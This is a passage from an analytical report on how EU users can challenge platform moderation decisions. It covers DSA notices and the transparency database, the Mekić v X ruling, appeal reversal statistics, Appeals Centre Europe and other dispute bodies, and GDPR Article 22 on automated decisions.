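The Commission's FAQ describes a statement of reasons, the notice that a user receives, as a tool that helps users understand and "potentially challenge" decisions. It gives the database different purposes, which are public scrutiny of moderation and better monitoring of illegal and harmful content. The claim that the database itself helps people challenge decisions therefore needs evidence of what it adds to the notice.

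Researchers and regulators can use the database to count restrictions, follow daily changes and find cases where a platform described the same conduct in two different ways, as the studies of X and Meta did. A regulator can then ask the platform to explain the difference. On 2 December 2026 the Commission discussed the database and the reports with the largest platforms and national regulators, according to its notice of a *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*. Researchers who need the content behind the entries can apply for it through a separate procedure under Article 40 of the DSA.

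Leyla would struggle even to find her own entry. Its `puid` code is unique within the platform, but Article 17 doesn't list that code among the things her notice must contain. Without it, she could search by platform, date and keyword, but TikTok files around 900,000 entries on an average day, and the same template sentence could appear in many of them. The entry drops out of the search function after 180 days and stays in downloadable daily files until day 540, after which the public can see only totals. The European Commission's *Explore Data Overview* rates the dashboard of statistics as the only tool that needs little technical skill, and two others as needing a lot.

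If she did find the entry, she would normally learn less from it than from a proper notice, unless the two contradicted each other. A platform might write to her that its team had reviewed the post but mark the same decision as fully automated in the database. She could quote the entry in her appeal, although the platform could answer that it had picked the wrong option, which would be believable given the record of mislabelling. Printing the code in every notice would make such checks possible with little effort, and adding a field for the result of an appeal would show which kinds of decision platforms most often reverse. Users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, but the database does not record the outcomes.

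The notice matters far more to an individual than the public copy does, and there is evidence that notices are often poor. In April 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a German civil rights organisation, filed complaints about Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. GFF (2025) alleges that users often cannot tell why a platform suspended their account or removed their post, get little or no further explanation when they ask, and so have little ability to dispute a mistaken decision. These are a campaigning organisation's allegations, but a Dutch court had already examined one set of notices in detail.

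### Mekić against X

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, used X to share a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for images of child abuse. X's automated system linked the post to child sexual exploitation, and X restricted his whole account. His posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of people who did not follow him, and X stopped suggesting his name when others began to type it. He learned of this from other users on 13 October. The ruling does not identify the kind of software involved.

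Mekić sued without a lawyer, through an EU procedure for claims of up to €5,000. X argued that three messages had given him the reasons. On 5 July 2024 the Court of Amsterdam went through them:

- An automatic reply of 15 October 2023 told him that a specialist would review his request and might respond "in select cases". He could not even tell from it that X had restricted his account.
- An email of 14 November explained that X has automated mechanisms for posts that may be associated with child sexual exploitation and may limit the reach of such posts. X couldn't prove that he had received it. The judge added that it would have been far too general anyway.
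- A letter from X's representative of 12 January 2024 named the post, and stated that X had found no breach of its rules and had lifted the restriction. It still left out the extent of the restriction and the routes of challenge.

X had therefore breached Article 17. X argued that it handles too many posts to send such notices, but the judge rejected this because the DSA requires more of very large platforms. X also argued that Article 17 protects specific posts and not whole accounts, and the judge answered that hiding an account hides the posts in it. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, reads Article 17 as also requiring platforms to send the statement without waiting for the user to ask. He also points out that the article contains only limited exceptions, for misleading commercial content and for law enforcement, and no general test of proportionality.

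The finding brought Mekić little under Article 17. The judge refused to issue a formal declaration of the breach, because Mekić now knew the reasons and had claimed no harm from it. The judge also refused to order X to send a proper statement, because X had supplied most of the information during the lawsuit and Mekić, already in court, no longer needed to be told that he could go there. A platform can apparently make up for a missing notice by giving its reasons during a lawsuit, which few users bring. Mekić won $1.87 for the part of his subscription that he had paid for and not received, plus €162.43 in costs. The judge also ordered X to give him a working point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay, up to €100,000.

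Once X had named the post, the mistake was clear without a model's rationale, because an article about a legislative proposal is not child abuse material. X had already reached that conclusion in its own review. Mekić had needed to know only that there was a restriction and which post had caused it. His restriction was also a type that users can prove, since anyone can test whether an account appears in search. Leerssen notes that a user whose posts merely rank lower in recommendations may be unable to prove it. The public database would probably not have helped Mekić, since X has only ever filed entries for supposedly illegal content.

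The ruling comes from a local court and does not settle the law for the rest of the EU. According to EU Law Analysis (2026), a blog by legal scholars, it is not yet clear from the case law whether individuals can enforce the DSA against the largest platforms in court alongside the Commission.

Mekić had much more success with the GDPR, which gives people a right of access to the personal data an organisation holds about them. He used it to request the notes on his account in X's internal moderation system. X provided them with large parts blacked out, claiming trade secrets. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the uncensored notes and considered each deletion separately. X had to show a concrete risk for each item and failed to do so for most of them, including the labels it had attached to his content. The court allowed X to withhold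 employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, since the times could help people who run bots.

An access request of this kind can supply the evidence Article 17 leaves out, and labels in an internal log are closer to the actual decision than an explanation written for the user. But the appeal ruling came only on 14 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, two and a half years after X restricted the account.

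## Appeals to the platforms themselves

Few users will go to court as Mekić did, and for most the practical way to challenge a decision is to ask the platform to review it. EU law gives them a right to do so, and platforms must publish how many people use it and how many succeed. The figures cover decisions by moderators and by all kinds of software, and do not separate language models from classifiers.

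### What Article 20 requires

Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months to complain to an online platform, electronically and free of charge, about any restriction that requires a statement of reasons. People who reported a post have the same right if they disagree with the outcome, so the user who reported Leyla's post could have complained if the platform had left it up. *EU Number of Appeals*, from Tumblr's owner Automattic, distinguishes between these two kinds of appeal. A "reversal" in the statistics can therefore mean that a platform took down a post it had first left up.

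The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds to conclude that the post breaks neither the law nor its terms. It must also do so if the complaint "contains information indicating that the complainant's conduct does not warrant the measure taken" (reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). It must send the complainant its decision, with reasons, and mention the remaining ways to challenge it outside the platform. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not take them "solely on the basis of automated means".

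The ban on full automation applies only to the complaint. Software may find and remove a post without any person looking at it, and may also process reports from other users. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), YouTube handled 221,631 of the 741,820 legal notices it received in the first half of 2025 with no human involvement. For many users, the complaint is the first point at which a person has to be involved. The article doesn't specify how long that person must spend on the case or what they must read, so a platform could comply with its wording without providing a full human review.

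### How often platforms reverse their decisions

On 17 February 2026 the European Commission announced that users had appealed 165 million decisions since the DSA began to apply, and that platforms had reversed almost 50 million (30%) of them. According to the Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, platforms published their first reports in the common format later that month, covering the second half of 2025, and a second round in August 2026.

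*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which Maynard compiled from the platforms' files for the second half of 2025, counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Platforms fully or partly reversed their decision in 17.7 million of them (39.1%). The table combines Maynard's figures for five social networks with figures that Trujillo and colleagues took from the same reports on the decisions each network made on its own initiative under its own terms and on the precision of its software. The last column is 100% minus that precision.

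| Platform | Decisions (millions) | Complaints (millions) | Complaints per 100 decisions | Share reversed | Share of software's flags that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.69 | 15.41 | 6.0 | 46.2% | 2.4% |
| Instagram | 55.92 | 8.67 | 15.5 | 39.9% | 3% |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 29.95 | 7.01 | 23.4 | 9.6% | 14% |
| Facebook | 171.81 | 6.64 | 3.9 | 30.1% | 4% |
| Snapchat | 19.79 | 0.13 | 0.7 | 11.8% | 6% |

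The complaints per 100 decisions are approximate because some complaints concern decisions from an earlier half-year, or decisions that followed a report and so do not appear in the second column. YouTube's complaints may also include some about advertisements, and adding its 48 million advertising decisions lowers its figure from 23 to 9. Platforms must also report the median time they take to decide a complaint, but Maynard's compilation leaves it out.

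The 39% for one half-year and the Commission's 30% for two years need not conflict. The Commission published its total ten days before the date Social Media Today gives for TikTok's report, so the total probably excludes that half-year. If it does, adding the new complaints gives about 210 million, with 32% reversed. The half-year rate also depends on how Google Search is counted, since it logged 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes. Maynard leaves these complaints out, and counting them as unsuccessful would lower the rate from 39% to 28%. The Commission does not explain how it handled such cases.

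Both totals also combine disputes over speech with disputes over product listings. The clothing retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that users contested, Google Shopping 90.3% and Amazon 67.1%. A seller whose listing is restored often had a different kind of dispute from Leyla's, and may have corrected the listing in the meantime.

Comparisons with earlier half-years are also unreliable. TikTok removed 27.8 million items in the first half of 2025, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), and about 112 million in the second. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that the second figure includes comments for the first time.

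### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A platform's reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions it overturns, does not show how often its decisions are wrong, because it leaves out decisions that nobody appealed. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, users appeal 10 of the removals, and it restores 3 posts. The reversal rate is 30%. Even if the platform decided all 10 appeals correctly, the error rate for all 1,000 removals could be anywhere from 0.3%, if the other 990 were right, to 99.3%, if they were all wrong.

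To narrow the range, one has to know who complains. Let W be the number of wrong removals, and suppose that people whose posts the platform wrongly removed are k times as likely to complain as people whose posts did break the rules. Then

W / (1,000 − W) = 3 / (7k).

If both groups complain equally often (k = 1), W is 300, and the reversal rate equals the error rate only in this case. If the wronged users are ten times as likely to complain, W is 41, and if they are a hundred times as likely, W is about 4. A user who knows she did nothing wrong has more reason to complain, so k is probably above 1 on most platforms, and the reversal rate probably overstates the error rate. But k could also be below 1 if, for example, people who break the rules for profit complain about every decision while ordinary users give up.

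This assumes that the platform judges complaints correctly, although it is reviewing its own work. If some of the 7 upheld removals were also wrong, the maximum rises towards 1,000. If the platform restored posts out of leniency, without conceding a mistake, the minimum could fall below 3.

TikTok's real figures give a range almost as wide. It made 258.69 million decisions, and after complaints it reversed about 7.1 million and upheld about 8.3 million. If the complaints were about those same decisions, its error rate could be anywhere between 2.8% and 96.8%. The reversal rate can be very misleading for a service that receives few complaints relative to its decisions, such as Google Shopping. Google Shopping received 2.26 million complaints in six months but files hundreds of millions of statements of reasons each month, so it received fewer than one complaint for every 500 listings. Nine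 in ten of those complaints succeeded, but this is not evidence that it wrongly removed nine in ten listings.

Changes in appeals over time can be more informative than their total at any one time. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses appeals to investigate a spike in Meta's enforcement. If Meta's systems had started to wrongly remove more posts, more users should have complained, and more complaints should have succeeded. The total number of appeals stayed steady. The method is sensible as long as people's readiness to complain stays the same, but a redesigned form or a vaguer notice could keep appeals steady even as mistakes increased.

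Reversal rates would be more useful if they were split by type of decision, because the totals do not show whether software's decisions are reversed more often on appeal than moderators' decisions. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, found that reports from before the common format gave figures for decisions, complaints and automated removals without connecting them. The common format puts appeals and automated means in separate files, as the list in Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) shows.

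### The error rates that platforms report

The common format also requires platforms to measure the accuracy, precision and recall of their software, which should help settle how many removals are wrong. Accuracy is the share of all items that the software classifies correctly, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that it catches.

Accuracy is a poor measure of moderation software because every harmless post the software leaves alone counts as a correct decision. Facebook reported accuracy of 1.00 with a recall of 0.52, so its software missed nearly half of the violations. If 100 of 100,000 posts break the rules, software that catches 52 of them and wrongly flags 2 harmless posts makes 50 mistakes, and its accuracy is 99.95%. YouTube reported accuracy of 0.99 for user content with a recall of 0.0015.

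For someone in Leyla's position, precision is the figure that matters, but it does not fit well with the complaints data. Instagram's precision suggests that about 3% of its 55.92 million decisions, or 1.7 million, were mistaken, yet it reversed about 3.5 million. The same calculation gives 6.2 million mistakes for TikTok, which reversed 7.1 million decisions. A platform cannot correct more mistakes than it made, so either the two sets of figures measure different things or the platforms overstate their precision. Precision covers only software, while users also complain about moderators' decisions and about reports that the platform rejected. Instagram may also count an account and its posts separately. Platforms could overstate precision because each measures it against its own reading of its rules.

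YouTube has the opposite mismatch, as 14% of its software's flags are mistaken but only 9.6% of complaints succeed. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a user who complains is less likely to be right than one picked at random from all those whose content was flagged. Either a large share of the complaints have no merit, or YouTube's reviewers uphold many mistakes. The error rates the two platforms report suggest that YouTube makes more mistakes than TikTok, though reversal rates alone would suggest it makes fewer.

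### Who complains and who does not

On four of the five networks in the table, fewer than one decision in six led to a complaint, and on Snapchat fewer than one in a hundred did. Many people presumably accept that they broke a rule, but others cannot tell whether they did. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* describe a survey in which nearly half of the respondents "didn't know the rule" that applied to their violation. Meta concludes that many people break rules by accident. That may be true, but the result is equally consistent with poor notices, and people who don't know a rule cannot judge whether the platform applied it correctly.

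Delay also discourages complaints. On Pinterest, Trujillo and colleagues found a median of 372 days between an item's creation and the decision about it. Few people will contest a decision about a picture they saved a year ago, and some will have forgotten it. People have more reason to complain when a video earns them money, which may partly explain why YouTube receives so many complaints for its size. These explanations are only plausible, because the networks don't publish who complains.

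Some people use the complaint form for purposes other than contesting a decision. In the second half of 2025, Tumblr received 153 appeals from people who had reported content. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* lists 144 as invalid because they did not contest an earlier decision. Tumblr upheld its decision in eight of the remaining nine and changed it in one.

### Suspensions for unfounded complaints

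Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to warn people who frequently file "manifestly unfounded" complaints, then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. These users keep their accounts but lose the free route of appeal during that time.

Platforms reported 1,654,304 such suspensions for the second half of 2025, and YouTube accounted for 1,516,915 of them, or 92%. The total is twice the number of suspensions for repeatedly posting manifestly illegal content (827,144). Platforms suspended only 438 people for sending unfounded reports about other users' content.

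The argument for suspensions is that staff time is limited. A person has to take part in each decision on a complaint, so each hopeless complaint delays someone with a good case. With language models, complaints also take almost no effort to write. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) warns that bad actors increasingly use AI to exploit the legal procedures that protect users, including those in the DSA. However, the warning is mostly about copyright notices, which people use to try to get other users' posts removed, and platforms hardly ever impose suspensions for unfounded notices.

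The platform decides which complaints are hopeless, although it is a party to the dispute. A channel on the history of extremism may lose videos again and again because software cannot distinguish documentary from propaganda. Its owner will then complain often because of the platform's own mistakes. If the platform has suspended the handling of her complaints when it removes the next video, she has no free appeal within the platform. A vague notice makes matters worse, because a user who does not know which rule she supposedly broke is more likely to write a complaint that looks unfounded.

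YouTube's numbers are also hard to reconcile with the word "frequently". Even if the suspended users had filed all 7.01 million complaints, they would have averaged fewer than five each. YouTube may have left the complaints it refused to process out of its total, or suspended the same people several times. Until it explains the figure, outsiders cannot tell whether it is stopping spam or appeals. YouTube could largely settle this by publishing how many complaints a typical suspended user had filed and how many of those had succeeded.

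### The Commission's case against Meta

Leyla's fourth step, a way to reply, is now the subject of a formal case. On 24 October 2025 the Commission published preliminary findings that Meta had breached the DSA on both Facebook and Instagram. According to *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the appeal forms did not appear to let users give explanations or supporting evidence. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that, in the Commission's view, both networks also used "dark patterns", designs that confuse or discourage people, in their tools for reporting illegal content.

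The objection to the appeal forms follows from the wording of Article 20, which makes a platform's duty to reverse a decision depend on what the complaint contains. A complaint submitted through a form that accepts only a click contains no grounds, so it never triggers the duty, and any second look is at the platform's discretion.

How much harm this did depends on the case. Instagram reversed 39.9% of contested decisions in the second half of 2025 and Facebook reversed 30.1%, so a second review corrects many mistakes even if the user can add little. If the post itself shows the mistake, a careful reviewer needs nothing more. Leyla's post is close to that because it includes the sentence about the man on the tram, though it doesn't include her later comment condemning him. A user whose photograph needs a caption to make sense, or who quotes a slur that friends use affectionately, may have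 no case without a chance to explain. Reversal rates can't be used to count how many such users lost, because their cases are among the upheld decisions.

Meta disputes the findings and says it has already changed its reporting options and appeals for EU users, according to Particle News' *EU Alleges Meta and TikTok Breached the Digital Services Act*. If the new forms accept explanations, the second half of 2025 includes time before and after the change, and later reports may show whether users who can argue their case succeed more often.

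Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok* sets out the next steps. Meta may examine the Commission's file, reply in writing and offer remedies, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It appears not to have taken a final decision on the appeal forms. In spring 2026 it made a separate preliminary finding against Meta, on children under 13. White's *EU preliminarily finds Meta in breach of under 13s restriction* reported that the Commission was still investigating other possible breaches by the company.

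### Language models in moderation and appeals

Like OpenAI, Meta uses language models in moderation. It stated in January 2025 that it had begun using them for a second opinion on some content before acting against it. If the second opinion prevents a wrong removal, it helps the user more than a good appeal would. But the remaining removals may be ones on which two systems agreed, and a moderator reviewing a complaint may be slower to doubt them.

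There is less evidence about appeals themselves. Kath and colleagues outline the appeals stage but don't name a platform that uses models to summarise evidence, such as video transcripts, for its moderators. Article 20 would probably allow such summaries, provided that a person really decides. But a summary could repeat the original mistake. If a model again reduces Leyla's post to "compares immigrants to rats", a hurried moderator will confirm the removal without reading her first sentence.

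The volume of complaints is large but manageable, although platforms could argue that it makes models necessary. A moderator who spent two minutes on each complaint, seven hours a day, could decide about 26,000 in 125 working days. At that pace, TikTok would need about 590 full-time moderators for its 15.41 million complaints, and YouTube about 270 for its 7.01 million. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators whose work is not tied to any language, although they also have other duties. Two minutes would be enough to read Leyla's post and her reply, but not to watch an hour-long video. For such a video, a model's summary with exact timestamps could help a reviewer find the disputed passage.

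## Appeals to an independent body: Appeals Centre Europe

When a platform handles a complaint, it reviews its own decision. Article 21 of the DSA lets users take the dispute instead to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent. The fullest figures on these appeals come from Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that accepted its first disputes in late 2024. They cover decisions by moderators and every kind of software, and the Centre does not report whether a language model was involved.

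### What Article 21 provides

The user chooses the body, and the platform has to tell users about this option. In the text that Prighter reprints, a body must be independent of platforms and users, have expertise in the rules it applies, and not tie its members' pay to who wins. The regulator certifies it for up to five years and must withdraw the certificate if the body stops meeting the conditions. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine such bodies. One works only in Hungarian, and a Maltese one specialises in marketplaces, gaming and financial platforms. The bodies normally have 90 days to decide, according to the law firm Freshfields.

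Users don't have to complain to the platform before going to a dispute settlement body, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. But Austria's certified body, which the regulator RTR runs, describes its procedure as open to people who have been through the platform's complaints process.

The platform pays for the appeal in nearly every case, and the user pays nothing or a nominal fee. If the body decides for the user, the platform bears all the fees and refunds her reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, she owes it nothing unless she manifestly acted in bad faith. The body's fees to the platform may not exceed the body's own costs.

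Article 21 does not let these bodies impose a binding settlement, so the platform can reject their decisions. It requires only that both sides engage with them "in good faith". The user can still go to court at any stage.

### One dispute from form to decision

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 describes the procedure. The Centre covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. If Leyla's network is one of these, she opens an account on the Centre's website and fills in a short form. Staff check that the platform removed the post within the last six months and that the dispute falls within the Centre's scope. The Centre does not take cases about illegal content, copyright, impersonation, hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it could not have helped Mekić even if it had covered X.

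The Centre then asks the platform for the post and waits 30 days. If the platform sends it, a reviewer checks whether the removal was consistent with the platform's own policies, including their exceptions, with reference to human rights. The exception for quoting an insult to condemn it would help Leyla here. The Centre sends its decision to her and to the platform, and the platform decides whether to restore the post. This takes 65 days on average.

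The Centre assesses whether the removal fits the rules, whatever led to it. A reviewer with the whole post and the whole rule can judge this without knowing the model's or the platform's reasoning.

In March 2025 a Romanian TikTok user challenged a suspension for hate speech. TikTok supplied the post in May, and the Centre ruled in the user's favour, finding that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok later confirmed that it had carried out the decision.

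### What the Centre decided

The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the twelve months, of which about 12,400 were eligible. By the end of March 2026 it had made 10,285 decisions. It examined the content in 2,907 of them and ruled against the platform in 1,714 (59%) of those. The other 7,378 were default decisions, in which the Centre ruled for the user because the platform had not supplied the disputed content.

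The table shows how much the results vary by type of dispute. Several numbers are approximate because the Centre rounds them, and the number of default decisions on suspended accounts is roughly what remains of the total.

| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Cases reviewed on the content | Share of these against the platform | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of someone else's post | nearly 5,000 | about 2,160 | 63% | about 1,100 |
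| Return of their own post | about 2,000 | about 590 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Return of their account | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |

Three-quarters of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted a post taken down, so the 59% mostly reflects disputes that are the reverse of Leyla's. Her prospects look worse, because the Centre found 35 of the 77 hate speech removals it reviewed (45%) unjustified. In contrast, it thought platforms should have removed 1,006 (70%) of the 1,433 posts they had left up after someone reported them as hate speech.

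Platforms may be making mistakes in both directions. But the figures also fit another explanation, that the Centre reads the hate speech rules more strictly than the platforms do and so overturns many refusals to remove posts and fewer removals. A ruling against a platform shows that an outside reviewer disagreed with it, but on a borderline post another reviewer might have agreed with the platform.

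### Decisions that nobody based on the post

Users won 9,092 of 10,285 cases, or 88%, if default decisions count as wins. Nobody examined the content in most of these cases, so the figure is a poor measure of how often platforms were wrong. If the platforms were right in every default case, the Centre would have found against them after a full review in 17% of all decided disputes. The true share of mistaken decisions could be anywhere between 17% and 88%, even if the Centre judged every reviewed case correctly.

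There is almost no information on suspended accounts. The Centre saw the content in about 3% of the suspension cases it decided, and it found that a third of those suspensions were wrong. That rate would apply to the other cases only if platforms had sent a representative sample, and they may have sent the cases that were easiest to find or defend.

If a platform does not reply, the Centre can open the link the user supplied and review the disputed post, provided it is still online. Appeals Centre Europe's first *Transparency Report* (2025) describes this practice alongside the first default decisions. The practice explains why the Centre could review two-thirds of the disputes about posts left up but only one-third of those about removed posts. Once a platform has deleted a post or closed an account, it may hold the only reliable copy.

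Without that copy a reviewer cannot check the platform's reasons, however detailed they are. If Leyla's platform sent only the model's rationale or its quote from her post, the reviewer would probably conclude that the post broke H2, since both leave out the man on the tram. In some suspension cases platforms have sent the Centre the short biography from the user's profile, which helped little.

A default decision can also disappoint the person who wins it. Leyla would have a ruling in her favour that contained no opinion on her post. It would probably carry little weight in court, and she would gain nothing if the platform ignored it. The Centre reports that frustrated users write to it every week.

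### Why platforms do not send the content

Platforms give several explanations for not supplying posts to the Centre. YouTube had not supplied any by October 2025, when it said in a statement carried by Black Belt News Network that the Centre lacked "the privacy safeguards necessary for us to share the user data". The concern is reasonable because removed posts can contain intimate or medical details. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first posts, though it still says that comments fall outside the DSA.

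In appeals over suspended accounts, platforms sometimes tell the Centre that they cannot locate the content, and sometimes that Article 21 does not cover repeated sharing of possibly violating material. Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, told Courthouse News that platforms often blame "operational limitations" (*Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*). Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension cases on Facebook and Instagram.

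Part of the difficulty may be that the Centre asks for the last post that led to the suspension. Most of the suspended accounts in its eligible disputes had supposedly broken account policies rather than rules about particular posts. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 108.7 million closed accounts in the first half of 2025, including 106.3 million under "account integrity", nearly all closed by software. If software closed an account because of how it was created or how it behaved, there may be no last post to send. The Centre would need the signals the software relied on, which platforms guard because they could help people evade detection.

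This can't excuse every failure to reply. A BBC story that MyJoyOnline republished in May 2026 reported that Meta frequently lifted bans when the BBC asked about individual cases. Meta could therefore find enough material to reconsider at least those cases. Regulators, platforms and dispute bodies are now working on common standards for such exchanges.

### Whether platforms carry out the decisions

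The Centre does not receive consistent data on what platforms do with its decisions. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society organisations, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. They rejected the rest or did not respond. Individual users have had some successes. For example, Meta restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude in March 2026, three months after the complaint.

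Meta's own implementation rates are higher but still low. For the first half of 2025, it reported 491 decisions about Facebook from all dispute bodies, 295 of them against the company, and said it had implemented 32%. For Instagram, Meta (2025) reported 241 decisions, 195 of them adverse, and an implementation rate of 23%. It doesn't explain whether these percentages are of all decisions or only the adverse ones. For Facebook, 32% would be about 157 decisions in the first case and about 94 in the second.

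*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that TikTok ended up handling content as the Berlin body User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and fewer than 7% at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, but Meta's own figures are consistent with these findings. The platform where a dispute arises may therefore matter more to the user than the strength of her argument.

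### Other certified bodies

User Rights had the same problem as the Centre. It received 8,749 cases in 2025 and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. In disputes over restricted content that it expected the platform to provide, 66% of its decisions were based on missing information, and nearly all of these favoured the user. Two independent bodies report the same gap, so the Centre's own systems can't fully explain it. When User Rights carried out a full legal review, it disagreed with the platform in 72.1% of cases, compared with 59% at the Centre. The two bodies cover different platforms and languages, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that one is more lenient.

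User Rights also sends the user's explanation to the platform at the start and invites it to reconsider. This settled 35.8% of its completed cases, although the rate was above half at one platform and about 2% at another. This may be the most useful part of the procedure for someone in Leyla's position, because the platform receives her argument and can change its decision without a ruling.

The Central European Appeals Hub in Slovakia is much smaller. It had concluded 165 proceedings, 16 of them through such an early correction. Eder and colleagues also report its complaint that platforms sometimes sent only brief, standardised submissions, which left it with a poor factual basis for its decisions.

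HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online, tested users' new rights between April 2024 and July 2025 by reporting illegal content to very large platforms and pursuing internal complaints and dispute settlement. It found serious deficiencies in how platforms implemented the new rules.

### Which disputes arrive and who pays for them

The disputes that reach the Centre are not a representative sample of platforms' decisions. Facebook received 6.64 million complaints in the second half of 2025 alone, while the Centre received 5,194 eligible disputes about Facebook in a whole year. A reversal rate does not measure a platform's error rate even when it is based on millions of complaints, and the Centre's disputes are a far narrower selection.

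The three civil society groups, which campaign against hate speech in Slovakia, Poland and the Balkan diaspora, brought more than 1,000 of the 2,907 reviewed disputes, and the Centre agreed with them 68% of the time. Without their cases, its overall rate of agreement would fall from 59% to roughly 54%. These groups choose posts that they expect a reviewer to condemn, which is a sensible way to expose weak moderation, but the results don't represent the typical post. The BBC story did not make this distinction when it reported that 83% of potential hate speech on TikTok "was not taken down". The 83% is 242 of the 291 disputes that the Centre reviewed.

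The system's financing also raises suspicion, because users choose the body and platforms pay for it, so a body that often rules for users could attract more cases and more fees. The trade association CCIA's *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) called for guidance on reasonable fees and for safeguards against abuse, before there were many decisions to judge. The fees per case can be significant compared with the cost of ordinary moderation. ADR Center's *Service Fees*, the price list of an Italian body, allows up to two hours of professional work for a simple case.

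The cap on fees and the rule on members' pay partly answer this objection, because they stop a body from profiting on a case and a reviewer from earning more by siding with the user. But a body that needs cases to cover its staff still has a reason to be popular with users. The Centre doesn't seem to always please them, since it upheld the platform's decision in 41% of the cases it reviewed and in about two-thirds of the reviewed suspensions. Platforms could also avoid default decisions by sending the Centre the content.

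Others might suspect the Centre of the opposite bias because it began with a grant from the Oversight Board Trust, which administers the appeals board that Meta created and funded, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes. According to RTÉ, this was a one-time payment, and the Centre now relies on the fees it charges platforms for each case. It has still often ruled against Meta, including in 71% of the reviewed disputes about posts left up on Instagram. Regulators could check for bias in either direction by giving several bodies the same hundred posts and comparing the results.

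## Article 22 of the GDPR: credit scores, a phone contract and Uber drivers

The dispute bodies under the DSA deal only with online platforms. When software refuses someone a loan or locks them out of their work, the main EU law for challenging the decision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers any kind of software, from fixed rules to language models. None of the leading disputes is known to have involved a language model. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores statistically, and Uber acted on customer ratings and suspicions of fraud. But courts will probably apply the tests from these cases to language models too.

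### What the article contains

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract has a legal effect. For the second kind, the GDPR's recitals give two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. They guide judges but create no duties of their own.)

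Deleting Leyla's post would probably not qualify. In July 2024 the Amsterdam district court held that X had made such a decision when its software hid Danny Mekić's account, which he used for work. Losing a single post about a tram ride would affect Leyla much less than losing the visibility of his account affected Mekić.

An organisation may take solely automated decisions of this weight in three situations:

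- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards. German law, for instance, lets tax offices issue assessments entirely by software.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards correspond to the fourth and fifth steps of a challenge, a way to reply and a reviewer able to change the result. The article doesn't specify a deadline, a form or which arguments must succeed. If the organisation relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards, so they differ between countries.

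Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin. An organisation may base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This rule is hard to apply to language models. The designer of a scoring formula can leave out a field for illness, but a model that processes an applicant's whole letter also processes any mention of her cancer treatment, and nobody can easily tell whether it affected the result.

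The duties to give notice and reasons are in Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR, which require an organisation to disclose that it takes decisions of the kind Article 22 covers and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". These duties are certain only for Article 22 decisions, which are those based "solely" on automated processing. An operator that puts an employee between the model and the final decision can therefore claim that it owes the person neither an explanation of the logic nor a review.

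### A ban, or a right that people must claim

Lawyers have read the phrase "right not to be subject" in two ways. On one reading, an organisation may automate its decisions until someone objects. On the other, Article 22 forbids the practice even if no one objects. The difference matters in practice because people can't object if they don't know that a decision about them was automated.

Luca Tosoni, a legal scholar, defended the first reading in a 2021 article. The text supports this reading, since the provision refers to a right and appears in the chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object to the use of one's data. When the GDPR bans something, such as most uses of sensitive data, it uses the word "prohibited".

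Europe's data protection authorities had adopted the second reading in guidelines finalised in 2018, and the structure of the article supports it. A person whose case falls under the contract or consent exception can already demand human intervention. If the main rule only let her demand the same thing, the exceptions would hardly change anything. The requirement of explicit consent would also be odd if silence were enough to permit the decision.

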